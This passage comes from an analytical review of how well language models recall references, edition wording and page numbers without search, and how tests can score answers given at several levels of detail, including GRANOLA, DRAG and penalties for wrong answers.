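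Part of DeepSeek's gap may come from how the wrong options were chosen. In the verse task, one was the most similar verse in the Quran, another was a verse two places away, and the third was that the verse did not exist. In the chapter task, two of the three wrong options were random chapters. These tasks also test recognition rather than recall, and the Quran is one of the most widely memorised religious texts. Its verse numbers appear in text far more often than the page numbers of an ordinary book, so these scores are probably the best that models can do with locators.

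### How models confuse versions

Hardly anyone has studied directly whether models can tell editions apart. The closest evidence is a small, informal test by Ben Kaiser, who in late 2024 asked eleven models to quote Bible verses from named translations. Ten correctly quoted John 3:16 from the New International Version (NIV), but Llama 3.3 70B wrote "one and only begotten Son", combining the NIV's "one and only" with the King James Version's "only begotten".

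Obadiah 1:16 is much less famous, and only three models quoted it exactly. Four others were off by a few words, for example writing "have drunk" where the NIV has "drank". GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote that the nations will "drink and swallow", a phrase from the English Standard Version, where the NIV repeats "drink". Llama 3.3 70B quoted the previous verse instead, almost word for word. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote a sentence about the Egyptian city of Tahpanhes, which does not appear in Obadiah.

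Kaiser's pass mark counts all eight failures the same, although they are very different errors. The test is also too small, and the models too old, to give a current error rate. Sanger, in *How to set up your LLM as a Bible study tutor*, describes models as "stunningly accurate" at quoting the Bible, but that is one user's impression. Neither source establishes how well today's models tell translations apart. Kaiser's results are more useful as examples of the errors a scorer should expect.

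In *The Bot and the Psalter*, Ernest Davis (2025) found similar errors even when the model could see the right text. He showed OpenAI's o4-mini-high a photograph of a psalter printed in Genoa in 1516, with the Psalms in several languages side by side. When he asked what the text was, the model quoted the Hebrew, Greek and standard Latin correctly, but its Arabic came from a different translation, which Davis found on a website. In another session he asked for a less familiar Latin version, and the answer began with "Beatus vir", the opening words of the Vulgate, where the page has "Beatitudo viro". This was not a closed-book test, and some errors may come from misreading the image, but the model seems to have given the familiar version instead of the one on the page.

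Revisions of the same translation should be even harder to separate. Rapacz and Smywiński-Pohl catalogued their collection by hand because the AI assistants they tried often failed to distinguish closely related revisions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the median similarity was 0.535 for any two English texts in the collection, 0.991 for two texts of the same translation and 0.995 for two copies of the same edition from different websites.

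A work with many versions may also be harder to learn. In *Multilingual in Name Only* (2026), three models reproduced the plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare", but none reproduced "The Fool Donkey", a fable that circulates in many variants. The paper suggests that no single version was common enough in training for the models to memorise it. That is plausible, but "The Tortoise and the Hare" is also much more famous, which could explain the difference. If the paper's explanation is right, a book can appear often in training text while the details of each edition remain in the long tail of facts that the text rarely repeats.

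### Testing a pair of editions

To test knowledge of editions directly, a tester can ask about the places where two of them differ. This takes several steps.

1. List the versions of the work, with publisher, year and format. A familiar name may not be enough, since the NIV of 1984 differs from the NIV of 2011.
2. Compare the texts by computer and select passages that differ. Check each difference against a scan of the printed book, because it may be a typing error in one digital copy.
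3. Ask for the same passage in each edition, in separate conversations. The prompt should identify the place without quoting any wording that occurs in only one edition.
4. Include some passages that are the same in both. If the model can't quote those either, its failures on the others show nothing about editions.
5. Classify every answer, using all the versions on the list and not only the two in the question.

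The classification can follow the errors that Kaiser and Davis found:

| Type of answer | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right edition | matches the named edition | "one and only Son" for the NIV |
| Wrong real edition | matches another published version | the Arabic psalm from a website |
| Blend | combines readings from two or more versions | "one and only begotten Son" |
| Invention | matches no version | the sentence about Tahpanhes |
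| Right edition, wrong place | matches a different passage | Obadiah 1:15 instead of 1:16 |

A blend is the hardest to confirm, because the odd wording may come from a real version that the tester doesn't have. Rapacz and Smywiński-Pohl count 194 distinct English New Testaments in their collection alone. When they could not identify a text, they searched for quotations of an unusual phrase from it, which often led to a particular publication. The same search would help testers trace odd wording in a model's answer. If an answer differs from the named edition by one word, and no other version has that word, it is probably a slip, and the scorer should record it separately from a wholly invented passage.

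The score should count pairs as well as single answers. A model that always quotes the 1831 *Frankenstein*, whichever edition the question names, gets half the single questions right, which looks like partial knowledge, but it gets no pairs right. A model that knows both readings but not which edition each belongs to has to guess twice, so it would get about a quarter of the pairs right. If the guesses are independent, it would get six or more pairs out of ten right only about 2% of the time.

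A model might also have learned both texts without learning their dates, especially if the training files lacked title pages. To check this, the tester can give the model a few sentences that occur only in the 1831 text, without naming the edition, and let it continue into the next passage that differs. If it continues correctly but fails when asked about "the 1831 edition", it has learned the wording but hasn't connected it to the year.

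The same approach works for page numbers, with a hardback and a paperback as the pair. A partly informed model can do fairly well by estimating. If it knows that a passage is on page 200 of the 300-page hardback and that the paperback has 420 pages, it can work out that the passage is near page 280 of the paperback. Only the exact page would be evidence that it remembers the paperback's pagination, and even that could be a lucky estimate.

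## Scoring answers at several levels of detail

Suppose a passage is on page 283 of a paperback and a model estimates page 280. If the answer key has only the exact page, this estimate gets the same mark as page 12. Dates raise the same problem. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 several times for the birth date of Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester. It answered March 22, May 19 and August 15, each time with the year 1958. The right date is December 1, 1958, so every answer was wrong, although the model had apparently learned the year. A key with only the full date would also have marked "1958" alone as wrong.

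Giving credit only for the most specific answer understates what a model knows and makes tests hard to compare. *Granuscore* (2026), which introduces a measure of how specific a text is, found that models did worse on tests with more specific answer keys.

Accepting every true answer, however vague, has the opposite problem: it can hide a loss of detail. *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) recounts an earlier experiment in which people described a film of a robbery. About 90% of their statements were correct soon after the film, and the figure was about the same 40 days later because their statements had become vaguer. A score that counted only correctness would have shown no forgetting.

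### How people choose a level of detail

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one study, people learned that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and then compared two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300". 90% preferred the narrow estimate, although only the wide one contains the right number.

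People make a similar trade-off when they answer. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 44 students 42 questions and let them choose a scale for each answer, such as centuries, decades or single years. The coarsest scale covered the whole range, so an answer on it could not be wrong. On the other scales, between 37% and 56% of answers were right, and accuracy did not fall steadily from coarse to fine. If the students had given every best guess on the second-coarsest scale, 67% would have been right, compared with 5% on the finest. They evidently chose finer scales for questions they knew more about.

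Goldsmith and colleagues separated what people know from what they choose to report. Forty students answered 40 questions at two levels of detail, for example dating the fall of the Berlin Wall to within two years and to within ten. They got 32% of the fine answers right and 75% of the coarse ones. When then asked which answer of each pair they would give as an expert witness, they chose the fine one 41% of the time. In later experiments, the choice depended mainly on whether confidence in the fine answer passed a threshold. People did not seem to work out which answer had the higher expected value, even when they were paid on a fixed schedule.

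Testers can also give language models the same test twice, with and without the option to leave blanks. The model first answers at every level of detail, then chooses one level or leaves a blank. The option to leave a blank is important. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, because a safe answer would have been too vague to be worth giving. When they could answer "don't know", they didn't have to choose between the two.

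### GRANOLA and response aggregation

Yona and colleagues turned the same trade-off into a scoring method for language models, which they call GRANOLA (from "granularity of labels"). The key for each question is an ordered list of answer sets, A₁ to A_ℓ, from the most specific to the least. If the question asks for the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, A₁ contains "Barbican Centre" and "The Barbican", A₂ could contain "London" and A₃ "UK". The scorer finds the smallest *i* for which the answer shares enough words with a member of Aᵢ, and calculates two scores:

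accuracy = 1 if the answer matches at any level, otherwise 0

informativeness = exp(−λ(*i* − 1)) for a match at level *i*, otherwise 0

The parameter λ sets how fast the credit falls. If λ is 0, "UK" is worth as much as "Barbican Centre". If λ is ln 2, about 0.69, each step down the list halves the credit.

The dataset has 12,452 questions covering 16 relations, such as a book's author or a person's place of birth. Yona and colleagues took the questions and the most specific answers from an existing test. A language model, PaLM 2-L, wrote the coarser answers using short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In a manual check of 124 questions, all the answers were true, but 6% of the questions had an answer that was too obvious to be informative, such as "a music label" for the question of which music label represents the singer Sarah Buxton. Another 9% had answers in the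 wrong order.

Yona and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 without giving them any reference text to consult. When the larger one gave its most likely answer, that answer was nearly always specific. Of its answers, 49.5% were correct at the most specific level, 5.6% were correct only at a coarser level, and 44.9% were wrong at every level.

They then tried a method called Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG):

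1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers.
2. Give all the answers to a language model and ask what they have in common.
3. Report what they share, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful.

DRAG turns the three wrong dates for Bils into the correct answer "1958". Across the dataset, accepting coarser answers raised DRAG's accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points, compared with about 5 for ordinary answers. DRAG's gain comes from marking the same answers differently, so it doesn't show how much DRAG improved the model's accuracy.

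The change in the answers themselves was smaller. With the medium-sized model, DRAG reduced wrong answers from 50% to roughly 36% and raised correct but coarse answers from about 5% to 20%. With DRAG, another 7% of answers were "I don't know". Fully specific correct answers must therefore have fallen from about 45% to about 37%, so aggregation made some correct answers less specific. Yona and colleagues report that average informativeness still rose. On these rounded figures, this is possible only if a coarse answer counts at least about half as much as a specific one.

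Standard accuracy fell steeply for people and things with few Wikipedia page views, while DRAG's accuracy at any level stayed nearly flat. Yona and colleagues conclude that models know something about rare subjects, but in less detail. They warn, however, that coarse answers are easier to guess, for example a country from the sound of a name. Such guesses should work about as well for obscure people as for famous ones, so they could partly explain why DRAG's accuracy barely changed.

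These results are from 2024, and the models are now old. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, tried DRAG on four recent open models with 1.2 to 31 billion parameters, asking when and where well-known people were born and died. DRAG improved the combined score for correctness and detail in six of eight comparisons, but it lowered Ministral 3 3B's accuracy on dates from 38% to 23%. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, worked with longer texts, where an answer may contain dozens of claims. They asked each model how confident it was in every claim and replaced the doubtful ones with vaguer versions. For all five models tested, including GPT-5.2, this left fewer errors than an adapted version of DRAG at the same amount of retained information. Newer models therefore still give too much detail,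 but aggregation does not reliably fix this. None of these studies tested page numbers.

### A ladder for page numbers

The same method can be applied to locators. For a passage on page 200 of a 300-page hardback with twelve chapters of equal length, the levels could be the exact page, a range of ten pages, the chapter and the half of the book. With λ = ln 2, these levels are worth 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

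Suppose a correct exact page earns 1 point and a correct ten-page range earns 0.5. A model that gets the exact page right 30% of the time and the range right 80% of the time would average 0.30 points by always giving the exact page and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 by always giving the range, so it does better with the range. A test that accepted only exact pages would give no credit for the range.

If the ten-page ranges are fixed blocks, such as 191–200 and 201–210, a model that answers "page 201" when the right page is 200 is only one page off but lands in the wrong block. It is better to accept any range of up to ten pages that contains the right page. The order of the levels depends on the book. In a 600-page edition of *Moby-Dick*, the 135 chapters average less than five pages each, so the chapter is more specific than the ten-page range.

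A wrong page number can still fall in the right chapter. If the model answers "page 204", the tester can look up which chapter contains that page and check whether it is the right one. Ellinger and Groh did this with dates, removing everything more specific than the year. Ministral's accuracy rose from 38.4% to 74.5%, so many of its wrong dates contained the right year. This is a good way to find out what a model knows, but the result belongs in a separate column because a reader who turned to page 204 would not find the passage.

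The coarsest level needs a guessing baseline. A random choice between the two halves of the book is right 50% of the time, and someone who knows how novels usually go can do better, because weddings and deaths tend to come late. If such a guesser picks the right half 75% of the time and a model does so 85% of the time, the model may know only about 40% of the answers and have guessed the rest.

### What the weights and penalties change

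The choice of λ is a value judgement. In the example, the ten-page range scores highest only if λ is below about 0.98. Someone checking a footnote needs the exact page and would set λ high, while someone looking for a half-remembered passage can leaf through ten pages and could set it lower. The number of levels can also change which answer scores highest, even when the model stays the same. If the tester adds a level for "within two pages" above the ten-page range, the range drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and its score from 0.40 to 0.20, so the exact page now scores highest.

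Weights based on information avoid this second problem. Ellinger and Groh give a correct answer the credit

*G* = log(*N* / *r*) / log(*N* / *f*)

where *N* is the size of the whole range of possibilities, *r* is how much of it the answer leaves open and *f* is what the most specific answer leaves open. In the 300-page book, the exact page earns 1, the ten-page range 0.60, the chapter 0.44 and the half 0.12. Adding a level changes none of these. "Somewhere in the book" earns nothing, which takes care of answers that are trivially true. Goren and colleagues use a similar measure for claims about people. By their count of Wikidata entries, a birthplace of London is worth 0.39 and a birthplace of England 0.28.

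GRANOLA's informativeness score has another weakness, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0. A model can then only gain by guessing, the same incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticise in ordinary benchmarks. Subtracting a penalty *c* for each wrong answer changes this. If an answer is worth *w* and has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*pw* − (1 − *p*)*c*

and a blank still scores 0.

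The penalty can change which level of detail scores higher. Suppose the model gets the exact page right 50% of the time and the ten-page range right 80% of the time, with λ = ln 2. Without a penalty, the exact page scores 0.50 on average and the range scores 0.40. With a penalty of 1, the exact page scores 0, the same as a blank, and the range scores 0.20.

Goldsmith and colleagues used the same arithmetic with money. A wrong answer cost one shekel, a correct coarse answer earned one, and a correct fine answer earned two or five, depending on the question. At two shekels, the fine answer pays off if it is at least 67% as likely to be right as the coarse one, and at five shekels if it is at least 33% as likely. The students responded only moderately to the higher reward, choosing the fine answer for 29% of the five-shekel questions and 19% of the two-shekel questions.

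The choice of weights matters even more when there is a penalty for wrong answers. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) trained models with a reward of 1/√*j* for a correct answer at level *j*, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. These weights fall slowly, so a correct answer at the ninth level still gets a third of full credit, compared with 1/256 if each level halves the credit. The table uses the earlier example of a model that gets 30% of exact pages and 80% of ten-page ranges right, and assumes that it gets 90% of chapters and 98% of halves right.

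| Answer | Right | Halving, no penalty | Halving, penalty 1 | 1/√*j*, penalty 1 | Information, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact page | 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Ten-page range | 80% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Chapter | 90% | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Half of the book | 98% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Blank | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the ten-page range scores best under all three sets of weights. With a penalty, the best answer depends on the weights and can be the ten-page range, the half of the book or, by a narrow margin, the chapter. A tester should therefore publish the share of correct answers at each level, so that readers can apply their own weights, and should choose the formula for any combined score before seeing the results. If the model chooses its own level, the prompt should also explain the scoring. Otherwise a low score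 may only mean that the model answered at a level suited to different weights.

Penalizing wrong answers can also change which real model scores better. Ellinger and Groh trained Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, to match the level of detail in its answers to its confidence. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% on kinds of questions it had not trained on. But when they compared its answers with the original model's one by one, ranking a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, the original won nearly half of the comparisons and the trained model won only 14%. In most of the trained model's losses, it had answered wrongly where the original had not answered.

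That ranking also has a weakness, because it places any true answer, even an uninformative one, above a blank. Ellinger and Groh found that generic answers such as "an author" won more comparisons than they lost against every model, trained or not. The equivalent for page numbers would be "somewhere in the middle".

A model can gain more from being vague when more of its details are wrong. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a supported claim 1 point, a supported but vaguer version 0.6 and an unsupported claim −1. Making doubtful claims vaguer or removing them raised the average score of GPT-5.4's long answers from 0.846 to 0.913, while removal alone raised it to 0.902. Vaguer wording added little because 92% of the original claims already had support. It may well help more with page numbers, since models probably get a larger share of them wrong.

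### Why text similarity does not work for numbers

Measuring how similar an answer is to the key is a poor substitute for scoring at several levels, because it barely separates correct coarse answers from wrong ones, even when the answers are words. Yona and colleagues tried BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Correct but coarser answers scored 0.28 on average against the most specific answer, and wrong answers scored 0.26.

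Numbers are even harder to score. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested BERTScore, which compares two texts by matching each token to the most similar token in the other. BERTScore gave 0.97 to a pair of sentences that differed only in whether revenue rose by 2% or 20%, and it rated "4%" as closer to "40%" than to "3.56%". This second error occurs partly because the software splits 3.56 into separate tokens, so no single token stands for the whole value, and partly because 4 and 40 look alike. In a test that systematically changed numbers in different sentences, BERTScore picked the pair that was closer in value 48% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

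Other similarity measures compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole text. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions like "Who owns over 15% of the company?", with one answer giving 20% and the other 5%. On average, the models matched the question to the right answer 54% of the time. With four-digit whole numbers, the size of many page numbers in long proceedings, they were right exactly 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The test used invented sentences about finance, but nothing suggests that the models would do better with page numbers. Niimi's similarity scores for whole references are therefore weak evidence about the page numbers in them.

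Comparing the digits as text does not help either, because it can score an answer that is more than 8,500 pages off higher than one that is off by a single page. The Lewis paper starts on page 9459. Turning 9459 into GPT-4.1's answer of 945 takes one deletion, while turning it into 9460 takes two substitutions.

A tester can extract the numbers and subtract them to get the distance between the answer and the truth. Yaniv and Foster's normalised error also accounts for the answer's precision. It is (*t* − *m*)/*g*, where *t* is the true value, *m* is the middle of the stated range and *g* is its width. If the passage is on page 200 and a single page counts as a width of 1, "page 203" has an error of 3, while "pages 205–215" has an error of about 1. The first answer is closer, but its error is larger because it gives an exact page. Recording both measures lets a tester distinguish a model that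 remembers roughly where a passage is from one that also indicates how rough its memory is.

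## Which parts of a reference models recall without search

Language models recall titles fairly well and page numbers badly, but few of the studies behind this finding were designed to test memory. The study by Niimi that produced the misplaced reference to Lewis and colleagues comes closest to such a test. GPT-4.1 gave five references on each of 20 computer science topics. Of these 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper but had at least one error, and 17 matched no paper.

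### Recall and citation counts

Niimi tested whether GPT-4.1 recalls a paper better when more works cite it. The study converted each generated reference and the real record into embeddings and measured their similarity, with 1 meaning identical. For 81 references to real papers (83 in the hand scoring), similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). Similarity was about 0.06 higher for each doubling of citations.

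Niimi proposes two thresholds in this trend, though neither marks a clear boundary. GPT-4.1 begins to shift from making up plausible details to recalling them at around 90 citations, and above about 1,200 it reproduces references almost word for word.

The lower threshold comes from fitting an S-shaped curve. Niimi rescaled the similarities so that the worst reference in the sample scored 0 and the best scored 1, then found the citation count at which the curve reaches one half:

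ln(citations) = 2.360 / 0.523 ≈ 4.51, so citations ≈ 90

A single worse reference in the sample would have moved the zero point, and therefore the threshold. The curve is also gradual, rising from one quarter to three quarters between about 11 and 740 citations.

The upper threshold of 1,248 citations comes from one paper, *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, the least-cited of those with near-perfect similarity. This one result shows that GPT-4.1 can get a paper with that many citations right, but not that it usually does. The four wrong references that Niimi prints beside the true ones are all to papers with more citations, from 2,613 to 19,612.

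Similarities also vary less among highly cited papers, which Niimi takes as a sign of near-exact recall. But similarity can't exceed 1, so scores already close to 1 have little room to vary.

The similarity scores are too high. GPT-4.1's reference to *Switch Transformers*, a paper with 3,143 citations, scored 0.864. It had the right title, but the wrong first author, year, venue, volume and pages. It named only one of the three real authors, Noam Shazeer, and listed him first instead of last.

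The hand scoring is easier to interpret. Niimi gave each reference 2 points if it was completely correct, 1 if it was partly correct and 0 if the paper did not exist, then split all 100 references at the median of 818 citations. The more-cited group averaged 1.245 points and the less-cited group 0.725. But the 17 invented papers were presumably counted as having zero citations and so placed in the less-cited group, where their scores of 0 automatically lowered the average.

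On that assumption, the published averages imply that 12 of 49 references to papers with more than 818 citations were completely correct (24%), compared with 3 of 34 references to real but less-cited papers (9%). The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. About three quarters of the references to the more-cited papers would have contained an error, which is hard to reconcile with almost word-for-word recall above 1,200 citations.

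Even a well-measured threshold would apply only to GPT-4.1 and computer science, because citation habits differ so much between disciplines. The highly cited papers that Rao and Callison-Burch sampled had a median of 3,567 citations in medicine and 500 in quantum computing.

### What the field correlations measure

Niimi also checked seven fields in each of the 68 partly correct references. References to more-cited papers had more correct fields, with a rank correlation of 0.667. The table gives the correlation for each field, with 95% intervals calculated from the sample size by Fisher's method.

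| Field | Correlation with log citations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.602 | 0.42 to 0.73 |
| Co-authors | 0.567 | 0.38 to 0.71 |
| First author | 0.504 | 0.30 to 0.66 |
| Journal | 0.373 | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| Pages | 0.305 | 0.07 to 0.51 |
| Volume | 0.252 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| Year | 0.038 | −0.20 to 0.27 |

Niimi reads this as a hierarchy in which GPT-4.1 learns titles and first authors earliest, co-authors and journals only for papers with more than about 1,000 citations, volumes and pages unreliably, and years hardly at all. This order is plausible, since titles and first authors appear most often in training data. But the intervals for journal, pages and volume overlap too much to establish an order among those three.

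A correlation also doesn't measure how often a field is right. If GPT-4.1 gave the correct year equally often for famous and obscure papers, the correlation would be about zero whether it was right for 90% of them or 10%. The first version of the study even contains evidence for the opposite conclusion about years, because Niimi reports in its appendix that the first author, year and title tended to be exact in partly correct references.

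Leaving out the 15 completely correct references makes the problem worse. If GPT-4.1 knows a famous paper's title, authors and journal, the reference stays in the analysis only if the model gets a number wrong, such as the year. The remaining famous papers therefore have too many wrong years, which lowers the correlation between citations and correct years. The same selection affects volumes and pages.

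The prompt is another possible cause, as it was for the wrong year in the Lewis reference. In a later study, Niimi asked two newer models for "famous" papers instead of "recent" ones and kept 2023 as the sample year. The paper prints four of the generated references. None is dated 2023, and two of the three that describe real papers have the right year. Four examples from other models are weak evidence, but they suggest that the word "recent" may have caused more errors than the sample year.

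A better analysis would report the share of correct answers for each field at each citation level, for all 83 real papers, and compare the accuracy on years with that of guessing. The study supports the claim that GPT-4.1 recalls more fields of famous papers, but it does not show that the model failed to learn years.

### When similar works merge

Besides errors that come from gaps in memory, Niimi describes a second kind, in which the model combines details of similar works. In Niimi's example, GPT-4.1 attributed *Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives* to Ian Goodfellow and six co-authors and placed it in *Communications of the ACM* in 2023.

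No such paper exists. Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative Adversarial Nets" at NeurIPS in 2014 and "Generative Adversarial Networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. The reference combines the main title of the first paper with the journal of the second, and its volume, issue and pages match neither.

Niimi compares the subtitle with the wording of survey papers on the same topic, but *Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives* (2013) is a closer match. Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville wrote it with Pascal Vincent. They also co-wrote both of the Goodfellow papers, so GPT-4.1 may have combined three works that share authors.

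GPT-4.1 also left Courville out of the author list. Both papers have eight authors, and it gave the first six and the last. Many reference lists shorten author lists this way, with dots in place of the missing names. GPT-4.1 probably learned the shortened reference and dropped the dots. Its list for the Lewis paper has almost the same form.

Niimi explains the merging with Hopfield networks, a simple mathematical model of memory. A Hopfield network stores each pattern as a low point in a landscape and recalls it by moving downhill from a partial cue. The low points of two very similar patterns can merge, and the network then settles on a blend it never stored. Earlier researchers showed that the attention mechanism in language models is mathematically related to a modern version of these networks. Niimi presents this as an analogy, not proof of what happened inside GPT-4.1.

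A simpler explanation fits the example equally well. Once GPT-4.1 had written "Generative Adversarial Nets" and a colon, a subtitle had to come next, and "A Review and New Perspectives" was a familiar one. A tester could check whether similar works interfere with each other by comparing papers that have a near-twin with equally cited papers that have none. If they do, the model should make more errors on the papers with a near-twin, and the wrong values should often come from the twin.

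Other studies have found errors that look like merging. Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, asked six versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, four of them without web search, for references on 25 topics in ear, nose and throat medicine. Some of the 1,947 references had extra authors, who had often written other works on the same list. Some DOIs were wrong only in the last digit and led to a different paper.

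The extra authors are probably substituted values, but the DOIs may not be. Many publishers number their articles in sequence, so a DOI with a small error will often belong to a real article. A wrong DOI that leads to another paper is therefore weak evidence that the model remembered that paper. The evidence would be stronger if the two papers had similar titles or shared an author.

### Accuracy field by field

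Studies of chatbot references in other disciplines did report how often each part of a reference was wrong. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six reviews on three mental disorders. The table shows the share of references to real works that had an error in each part.

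| Field | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 6% | 3% | 16% |
| Authors | 14% | 6% | 15% |
| Journal | 14% | 4% | 15% |
| Year | 22% | 16% | 23% |
| Volume | – | – | 30% |
| Issue | – | – | 28% |
| Pages | – | – | 30% |
| Any of volume, issue and pages | 34% | 13% | – |
| DOI | – | – | 38% |

All three models made more mistakes with numbers than with words. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because both teams used titles and authors to decide which references were real. A reference with a badly wrong title counts as invented and drops out of the table, while one with a badly wrong page number stays in. In their methods section, Linardon and colleagues don't mention web search, which ChatGPT offered by then, so their test may not have measured recall alone.

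Even so, the figures show that models do learn years. GPT-4o got 77% of the years right. Linardon and colleagues had asked for works from about the last ten years, so a random guess among ten equally likely years would be right 10% of the time. Some of the remaining errors may not be failures of memory, since Walters and Wilder found that models often gave the date when an older work went online instead of the year it first appeared.

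Results within one discipline can vary as much as results between models. In a general review of depression, 15% of GPT-4o's page ranges and none of its titles were wrong. In a general review of body dysmorphic disorder, a much less studied condition, 61% of the page ranges and 43% of the titles were wrong. Each review contributed only a few dozen references, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large.

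*Where Fake Citations Are Made* has a much larger sample, drawn from nine open models. It counts correct fields among all references, including invented ones, so its percentages are lower. It doesn't cover volumes or pages. These are the results for four of the models when the prompt asked for five references:

| Model | Authors | Title | Year | Venue | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16% | 46% | 43% | 40% | 55% |
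| Qwen3-30B Base | 19% | 57% | 52% | 39% | 28% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 15% | 53% | 46% | 33% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 8% | 22% | 26% | 20% | 13% |

Models generally do worst on authors, then venues, and best on titles and years, which are about equal. According to the paper, this holds for every model, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B got fewer titles right than venues when it had to give 10 or 15 references.

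Asking for more references lowered accuracy in most fields. Qwen3-30B Base got 57% of titles right in lists of five and 33% in lists of fifteen. The first two references in a list were the most accurate, so the models seem to start with the works they know best. Citation style made almost no difference to accuracy. A tester can therefore choose any style, but should keep the list length fixed.

The studies disagree most about how well models recall authors. Author names are among the easier fields for GPT-4 and GPT-4o but by far the hardest for the open models. Counting invented references explains only part of this difference. Even if every correct author list from Qwen2.5-32B came with a correct title, at most 35% of its correct titles would have correct authors.

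The open models are smaller, and computer science papers can have very long author lists. The scoring may also matter, because the author field passes or fails as a whole, while Niimi scored the first author separately and accepted shortened lists. Requiring all authors instead of only the first lowered accuracy by 11.1 percentage points in Rao and Callison-Burch's search-based test. Testers should score the first author and the full list separately.

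In the same study, the researchers also identified small groups of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B whose activity was associated with errors in a particular field, then switched off each group and generated about 100 references. Switching off the 78 neurons for authors raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%, and switching off those for titles raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%. Switching off the groups for years and venues lowered accuracy in those fields. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* concludes that errors in different fields have partly different causes, but each gain amounts to only about six more correct answers.

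### The unusual case of DOIs

The studies disagree even more about DOIs. Qwen2.5-32B got more DOIs right than titles, and *Where Fake Citations Are Made* takes this as a sign that the model has memorized unusually many of them. If so, DOIs would be an exception to the pattern for numbers, since they are long and mostly hard to guess.

The scoring may also explain why DOIs were marked correct more often than titles. When a reference had a DOI, the program first looked up the DOI's record and then compared the other fields with it. If the model attached the DOI of a different paper, the DOI could count as correct and the title as wrong. The two rates differ by 9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B, so at least 9% of its references must have had a "correct" DOI and an incorrect title. Linardon and colleagues also found such mismatches in GPT-4o's invented references, where 21 of the 33 DOIs it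 supplied led to real but unrelated articles.

Tests that choose the paper in advance avoid this problem, and models do much worse on them. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini the authors, title and year of 50 publications about COVID-19 and asked for the rest of the record. The model left 38 DOIs blank and supplied 12 wrong ones, of which eight did not resolve and four led to other works.

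These were obscure publications, each cited by 10 to 19 works in the database, so the result is little evidence about famous papers. The model left most of the DOIs it didn't know blank, whereas GPT-4.1 didn't leave the pages of the Lewis paper blank. It guessed full publication dates, usually giving 1 January of the year in the prompt, and only 10% of those dates were exactly right.

Publication type was an easy field in the same test. GPT-4.1 mini correctly classified 70% of the 50 publications as articles, books or chapters, but 30 of them were articles, so answering "article" every time would have scored 60%.

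Older results for DOIs were also poor. Rao and Callison-Burch report that Chelli and colleagues (2024) found only 16–20% of DOIs correct in medical references. The studies without search support a rough order: models recall titles better than volumes, pages and probably DOIs. The positions of years and authors vary. The open models recall years about as well as titles, but GPT-4 recalls years less well than journals. The rank of authors depends heavily on the model and the scoring.

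### How often the whole reference is invented

Older studies mostly counted how many references existed at all. Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented. For GPT-4o, Linardon and colleagues found 35 invented references out of 176, or 20%. The two studies covered different topics, so the similar rates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't mean that progress stopped. Within the GPT-4o study, the rate varied by topic, from 6% for depression to 28–29% for the two less familiar disorders.

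The rate of invented references also varies widely across models. *GhostCite* reports rates from 14% to 95% for 13 models. The rate rises from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, probably in part because recent papers have had less time to appear in training data. But an invented paper has no true date, so the study can only sort it by the year the model wrote. The rate would therefore also rise if models tended to give invented papers recent dates.

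Pastucha and colleagues found that between 0% and 26% of references were completely false, depending on the chatbot and the day. Their abstract links higher citation counts to fewer errors, but the link was statistically significant only for the oldest version of ChatGPT. This is weak evidence against Niimi's finding because all 25 topics came from guidelines with at least 100 citations, which leaves out obscure works, and because the study counted citations to the guideline behind each question rather than to the references in the answer.

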